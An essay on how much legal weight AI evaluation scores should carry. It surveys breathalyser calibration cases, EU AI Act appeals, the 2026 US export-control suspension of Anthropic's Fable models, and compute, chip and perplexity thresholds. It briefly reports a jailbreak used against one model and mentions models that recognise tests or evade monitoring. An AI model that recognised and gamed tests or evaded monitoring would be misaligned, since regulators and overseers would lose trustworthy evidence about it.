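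The court also halved how far each of the four readings could be from their average, to 0.005 percentage points or 5% of the average, whichever was greater. For example, readings of 0.080, 0.083, 0.088 and 0.093 average 0.086. All four were close enough under the old tolerance of 0.01, but the new one required them to lie between 0.081 and 0.091. The first and last fall outside that range, so the driver would have to blow again.

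These safeguards did not prevent a later human failure. To calibrate a machine, a technician exposes it to vapour from an alcohol solution kept at 34°C. The vapour's strength changes by about 7% for each degree, so the technician must first check the temperature with a thermometer traceable to NIST's standards. If the solution were one degree too cold, the machine would be calibrated to read high, and a driver at 0.075% would score just over the limit. In 2016 prosecutors accused a state police sergeant of skipping this check and falsely certifying that he had done it. More than 20,000 people had taken tests on machines he had calibrated.

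Eileen Cassidy, one of those drivers, had pleaded guilty before she learned of this. The state argued that other checks in the process made the thermometer unnecessary. In *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the court held that the state had not proved its claim and that results from the affected machines were inadmissible. Cassidy had died by then, but the court vacated her conviction anyway. A driver could not have found the problem in the record, which contained a signed certificate that the sergeant had done the check. An AI regulator likewise needs someone to audit the laboratories, for example by sending them answers whose correct marks are already known. It also needs a way to find every developer whose score depended on a faulty grader.

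### Appeals under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has more than one route of appeal, depending on which body made the decision. Some high-risk systems, mainly biometric identification systems and those that are part of an already regulated product, may have to be assessed by a notified body (an independent organisation authorised by a member state). If the notified body refuses a certificate, it must give detailed reasons, and the Act requires a procedure for appealing its decisions. The Act does not specify who hears the appeal, how quickly, or whether the provider can have a retest.

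Few providers can use that procedure yet, because in 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone the obligations for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI in regulated products.

The European Commission itself supervises general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The developers' obligations took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It must state its reasons when it demands access. Afterwards it can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

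Before taking such a measure, the Commission must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases it can act first and hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards, which is close to the rule in *Barchi*. After sending a developer preliminary findings, it can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer then has two months to go to the General Court. The EU courts have full power to cancel, reduce or increase a fine. They review a withdrawal for legality, and tend to leave complex technical judgements to the Commission unless it has made a manifest error. Suing does not suspend the decision, so a developer that wants a suspension must ask for it separately and show urgency. The Act itself does not guarantee a second run of the Commission's evaluation.

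### Eighteen days in June

American developers have less to rely on. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the US arrangement a de facto licensing system, and wrote in mid-October that the government had still not published the framework behind it. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* dates the framework's reported completion to early August.

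Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, tells security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities, according to Reddy in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Developers may then ask whether an unreleased model counts as covered. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points to a clause under which nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". A developer that cannot see the benchmark cannot practise for it and would struggle to show that the agencies had run it wrongly.

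Ten days after that order, the Commerce Department used a different law against Anthropic. On 12 June it sent a letter barring all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export licence requirement on one company immediately and without public rulemaking.

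The letter included no test result. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards. Anthropic says the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a codebase and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

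An agreed test could have narrowed that dispute. An independent laboratory could have given Fable and a rival model the same tasks and compared how much each helped an attacker. Instead, outsiders argued over reports of the findings. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who had reviewed them and thought the testers were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI".

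The legal reasons were also thin. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries but covered foreign nationals from every country. The letter also did not explain which of those uses the models enabled. It is doubtful that answering a user's question "releases" a model, since the user never sees its weights or code. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was plausible, but less plausible the further the order reached beyond the weights.

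Anthropic had few formal ways to contest this. The export control statute exempts Commerce's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the part that lets courts review whether an agency acted arbitrarily. A company can apply for a licence or appeal to a senior official in the same department. It can also sue, but it would have to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that the evidence was weak.

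A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company, which makes software for lawyers, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Some of its developers were Canadians, and it described the harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that Legion dropped the case after access returned. The court did not rule on the order.

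Access was restored through negotiation. On 26 June Commerce cited "significant progress" with Anthropic in a letter allowing a list of named organisations to use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later it withdrew the remaining controls, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that both models were back on 1 July. The commerce secretary, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks" but gave no score or threshold, so another developer could not tell how to avoid a similar order.

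Informal control can be even harder to challenge. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July, found that the government had begun to decide which companies could use new models. A White House official denied that the government approved releases. Courts generally review only an agency's final decisions, so a developer may first have to prove that the government made one.

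A court stopped the government when it did take formal action. The Pentagon had separately declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the judge temporarily blocked the measure, then ruled against the government in August.

### Making the government go to court

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would see the evidence and answer it before a neutral judge, who would treat a failing score as part of that evidence and not as a ruling in itself.

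The Supreme Court has required something similar for censorship. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it held that a film licensing board had to go to court itself, prove its case, and get a quick ruling. It is unclear whether these safeguards apply to AI models. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) is unsure whether weights are speech but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing system.

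The bill's weakness is the word "imminent", because a test may show that a model could help someone build a weapon without showing that anyone is about to build one. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Its threshold also looks higher than the one Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in June. In an essay Rozenshtein quotes, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model that third-party assessment found "to present unacceptable risks".

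An article in War on the Rocks suggests a compromise between the bill and the June order. The government would still bear the burden of proof, but an agency would decide first. The agency would need an independently validated finding and a written determination, its orders would lapse if it missed its deadlines, and a court could review the result. This suits test scores better, because an agency can rerun a disputed evaluation in days, while most judges would have to appoint someone to do it. The compromise would require an act of Congress. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop any compulsory approval system without one.

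### Can the public challenge a pass?

All these procedures help a developer that has failed. People who think a dangerous model wrongly passed have much weaker rights, especially in the United States. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion challenged FDA's decisions to relax its conditions on mifepristone. The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the case because the doctors neither used nor prescribed the drug and could not show that the decisions had injured them. Legion could at least point to a tool it had lost, but someone worried that a model might cause a catastrophe would face the same objection as the doctors.

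Congress lets anyone ask NHTSA to investigate whether a car breaks a safety standard. The agency must answer within 120 days and publish its reasons if it refuses. But in *Center for Auto Safety v. Dole* (1988), the federal appeals court in Washington held that courts cannot review such a refusal.

EU law has gone further for cars. A German authority approved a software update for Volkswagen diesels that still reduced emission control outside a certain temperature range. In *Deutsche Umwelthilfe* (2022), the Court of Justice held that an environmental association must be able to challenge that approval in the national courts. The decision relied on a treaty on access to justice in environmental matters, so it does not obviously extend to AI. Anyone who believes that someone has broken the AI Act's rules may complain to a national authority, but the Act does not entitle them to a new test.

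A legislature could let anyone who presents credible evidence of a wrongful pass request a retest, and let a court review an unexplained refusal. But critics could abuse repeated testing as easily as developers can. A model that answers 92% of questions safely has about a 1% chance of scoring below 900 on a 1,000-question test. If critics run ten such tests, the chance of at least one score below 900 is about 10%. Critics should therefore have to disclose every run, including those the model passed.

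## How much legal weight a score should carry

A law can give a score any of four effects. The score can settle whether a product is lawful, create a rebuttable presumption (a legal conclusion that stands unless the affected party proves otherwise), trigger a closer review, or serve as one piece of evidence that officials weigh with the rest. A developer most needs a right of appeal when a low score alone can keep its model off the market.

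### Four effects of the same score

Suppose a model has a true rate of 91% on a safety test but scores 89%, and the pass mark is 90%. If the score is a verdict, the developer can't release the model unless the result is overturned. If the score creates a presumption, the developer can still release the model if it persuades the regulator with better evidence, such as a larger test, but it has to pay for that evidence and may not succeed. If the score triggers a review, the regulator looks more closely and the developer loses a few weeks. If the score is only evidence, officials may give it little weight, but the developer can't count on that when planning the release.

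| Effect | Example | Cost of a wrong score | What the maker knows beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Medicine caps | A good product is banned or a bad one sold | The result that makes the product lawful |
| Presumption | The EU's compute threshold | The expense of rebuttal, or an error that stands because nobody rebuts it | Who has to prove what |
| Trigger | US chip licences | A needless review, or a dangerous product that nobody examines | Whether a review will happen, but not how it will end |
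| Evidence | Drug trials | Small if officials notice the error | Roughly what officials will consider |

A law can also combine these effects. In the earlier example of a 1,000-question test with a legal minimum of 90%, the regulator could clear any model that gets at least 916 right and give every other model a second test of 10,000 fresh questions, with a pass mark of 9,050. A model with a true rate of 92% would have a 30% chance of needing the second test, but would then almost certainly pass it. A model at 88% would almost certainly fail both. A model at exactly 90% would be cleared about 10% of the time instead of 5%, because it has two chances. Most good models would take only the short test, and no model would be banned for failing it.

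A trigger is much less use against errors in the other direction. If a dangerous model scores well, nobody looks at it again.

### The EU's presumption at 10^25 operations

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The law then treats the model as posing systemic risk. The developer may still sell it, but this classification triggers duties to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

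Developers can estimate the figure before they start training. For an ordinary language model, it is about six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs:

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24

This is just under the threshold, and training on 20 trillion tokens would put the model over it. The Commission's guidelines accept an estimate within 30% of the true figure, so a developer this close can't be certain which side its model is on. Still, the developer can make this estimate before the model exists, when it can't yet run a benchmark on it.

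A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer may argue in the notification that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It has to substantiate that argument, and the Act doesn't suspend its duties while the Commission decides. If the Commission is not convinced, the classification stands.

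The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It bases the decision on the criteria in Annex XIII: the number of parameters, the training data, the computation, the kinds of input and output, benchmarks and other evaluations of capability, the model's reach in the EU market and its number of users. The annex presumes a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. It does not specify a benchmark or a score, so a benchmark result serves only as evidence in the decision.

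Six months after designation, the developer may ask for a reassessment if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. That is a long time for a model the developer may replace within a year, although a wrong designation creates extra work and does not ban the model.

### A presumption in the developer's favour

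By contrast, if a high-risk system follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers, so an authority that disagrees has to show why. A developer may prove compliance some other way, but few will want the extra work and uncertainty.

An error in a standard spreads to every product that follows it. EU law partly remedies this by letting a member state or the European Parliament object to a standard, after which the Commission can withdraw the reference to it.

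The standards are late. The Commission first asked for them by April 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to finish the main ones by the end of 2026, including permission to skip a final vote. The Commission must then assess each standard before citing it. The high-risk obligations have been delayed and now start to apply in December 2027, which gives companies some time to adapt. If the standards are still missing, the Commission can write common specifications, which create the same presumption.

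Most of the drafts concern procedures, such as managing risk and controlling quality. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare how accurate the systems are but sets no minimum. A company could therefore gain the presumption by running its tests properly, whatever the score.

### Chips designed to stay under a line

US export controls on AI chips use a score that nobody has to measure, because it follows from the chip's specifications. Total processing performance (TPP) is:

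TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, with each step counting as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers involved. Chip makers usually advertise a speed that already counts both operations, so the score is that speed times the bit length. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, above the threshold of 4,800.

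The rule also specifies the details that could change the result, so two engineers with the same data sheet should get the same score. It uses whichever bit length gives the highest score, and it excludes the speedup from skipping zeros, which would double the A100's score to 9,984.

That precision made the rule easy to design around. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that reached a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the A100's processing power but a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second. A year later Commerce dropped the condition on link speed and added a measure of performance density, the TPP divided by the chip's area, to stop makers from avoiding the rule by selling several small, powerful chips in place of a large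 one.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Position under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Over both limits set in 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | Under the 2022 limit on link speed |
| RTX 4090 D | About 4,700 | Under the 2023 limit of 4,800 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Under a 2023 limit of 2,400 for less dense chips |
| H200 | About 15,800 | Under the 2026 ceiling of 21,000 for case-by-case review |

The H20 also exposed a problem with the validity of TPP, which doesn't count memory speed. The chip did far less arithmetic than the H100, Nvidia's best chip at the time, but moved data in and out of memory faster, which matters a great deal when a company runs a finished model for its users. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence anyway. By August the government had agreed to grant licences, and Nvidia had agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from those sales.

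In January 2026 Commerce relaxed the rule for powerful chips bound for China. It had previously presumed it would refuse licences, but it now considers applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits. Exporters must also meet several conditions, including testing of the chip by an independent laboratory in the United States.

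Throughout, chip makers could calculate their score exactly and still not know whether they could sell, because the score determined only whether they needed a licence, and officials and politicians decided the rest.

### What California and New York ask for

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set no pass mark. Both use a computation threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, to decide which models they cover. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

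Under SB 53, such a developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, meaning roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

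The developer therefore sets its own threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks in which developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards. If a company promises extra security for any model that solves half of a set of hacking tasks, California can penalise it for breaking that promise, but not merely for choosing half when a quarter would have been wiser.

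The RAISE Act now works in a similar way. It requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. That prohibition, which the governor's amendments removed, would have required a judgement about each model but still set no numerical threshold.

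According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would build on these laws by writing them into federal law, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, a later post by OpenAI's head of global affairs (Lehane, 2026), calls for mandatory federal rules based on capability but does not propose a test or a pass mark.

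Training computation is becoming a less reliable way to choose which models a law should cover. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter there adds that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed 10^26 operations.

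Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOPs. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, objects that this could burden smaller companies and favour rich ones. His figures, reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), put the threshold at about a hundredth of the compute leading models use. McCandlish's disclosure weakens that comparison, since some leading models evidently use much less. But a low threshold covers more models that pose little danger, so it makes sense only if the consequences of crossing it are mild or a revenue test exempts small firms.

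### A speed limit based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different number, perplexity, as a shared yardstick (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted developers to agree not to cross certain limits until they had reached specific milestones in understanding and monitoring their models.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to assign a probability to every possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then:

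log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

Better models score lower, and one that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives OpenAI's scores as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68.

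Models would soon reach a legal limit set at 0.70. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, calculates that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. The fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken nearly three years at the old rate but would take less than five months at the new one, so legislators who spent a year debating the limit would probably be too late.

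Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, endorsed the idea on 30 November. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safety methods improve. Their proposal has a quantity to measure, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

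The measurement is not yet comparable between companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and −ln(p) sums to 91 for each. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, they score 0.91 and 0.70, and only the second reaches the limit. Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove this distortion. The companies would also need to use the same test text, which none of them had trained on, whereas OpenAI's figures come from its own private code.

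Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, accepted that perplexity figures are useful and published Anthropic's own. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he finds three drawbacks to using them as a limit, including that perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems and behaving well. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

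| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that a model with a good perplexity score is at least fairly capable, but that one with a poor score isn't necessarily weak. A good score could therefore reasonably trigger a review, but models with poor scores should not be exempt.

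Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily worsen a model's score without weakening the model, as 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, though it may be extremely capable. A developer could also do this more subtly, by training a model that scores 0.69 to give one token in 50 a probability of only one in 10,000. If its other predictions stayed the same, the model's score would rise to 0.86. Nvidia could get under the chip limits only by selling a chip that was worse in some respect, whereas this developer would give up almost no capability.

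Larsen and colleagues nevertheless think a perplexity limit would be harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, as long as competent auditors inspect the training data and algorithms. They support it as part of a wider agreement. They also worry that companies would keep inventing better pretraining methods without using them, then advance very quickly if the limit were lifted or broken.

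The third objection is that if the limit applies only to pretraining, developers will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to teach a model unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Among public reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast (plausibly 35% to 75%) as at the frontier of such models. Companies might exceed that rate if they had no other way to improve their models.

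Kaplan would instead track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. This covers more of the danger but brings back the difficulties of benchmarks, including saturation and models that recognise tests. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps like those on a thermometer. A single legal limit doesn't need equal steps, as long as higher scores reliably mean more capable models. But if a law raised the limit by ten points a year, nobody would know how much extra capability each increase allowed unless the steps were equal.

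### The case for a number and the case for judgement

Antonin Scalia, then a Supreme Court justice, made the classic argument for firm rules in *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules* (1989). He argued that rules let people predict how the law will treat them, treat like cases alike, and support judges when the right decision is unpopular. All three arguments apply to test scores. If the law requires a score of 90%, a developer can plan for it, and a rival with friends in government has to meet it too. An official under pressure from a furious company, or from a president who wants a model released, can point to the number.

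In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend using the amount of computation spent on training a model as a regulatory threshold. They argue that it is simple to estimate, known before release and fairly easy for outsiders to check. But they recommend it only as a first filter to select models for closer scrutiny, not as the basis for deciding which safeguards a model needs.

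Judgement works better than a fixed rule when the rule's number measures the wrong thing or the world changes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Problems with Rules* (1995) that rules cover cases they shouldn't and miss cases they should, and that their clarity helps people evade them. The A800 is an example. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between computation and AI risk is uncertain and changing quickly. McCandlish's figures support this. An official who could look at the whole record would not have let o3 through while stopping GPT-4.5.

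Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) helps explain why the answer differs between products. Working out a precise rule in advance takes a lot of work, so it is worthwhile when the rule will decide many similar cases. Thousands of medicine packages are alike enough for one test. Only a few developers release frontier models, each model differs from the last, and the test may be out of date within a year. On Kaplow's reasoning, this favours using judgement for the final decision, although developers who spend billions on a model have an unusually strong interest in knowing the rule beforehand.

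How well a score resists pressure depends on who can waive it. Officials suddenly imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20 despite its score of 2,368, and the requirement did not last once Nvidia negotiated with the White House. A score restrains officials only if the law sets out what they must do when a product reaches it. Officials' judgement can also be made more resistant to pressure if they have to publish their reasons and a court can review them.

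For most AI evaluations today, a rebuttable presumption seems the best compromise. A developer whose model passed would be entitled to release it unless the regulator produced specific evidence of danger, and one whose model failed could still release it by proving that the score was misleading. Both sides would know beforehand who had to prove what, and either could challenge a bad measurement. The presumption should be weaker where the test is easy to game. A score that measures only capability, such as perplexity, should never create a presumption of safety.
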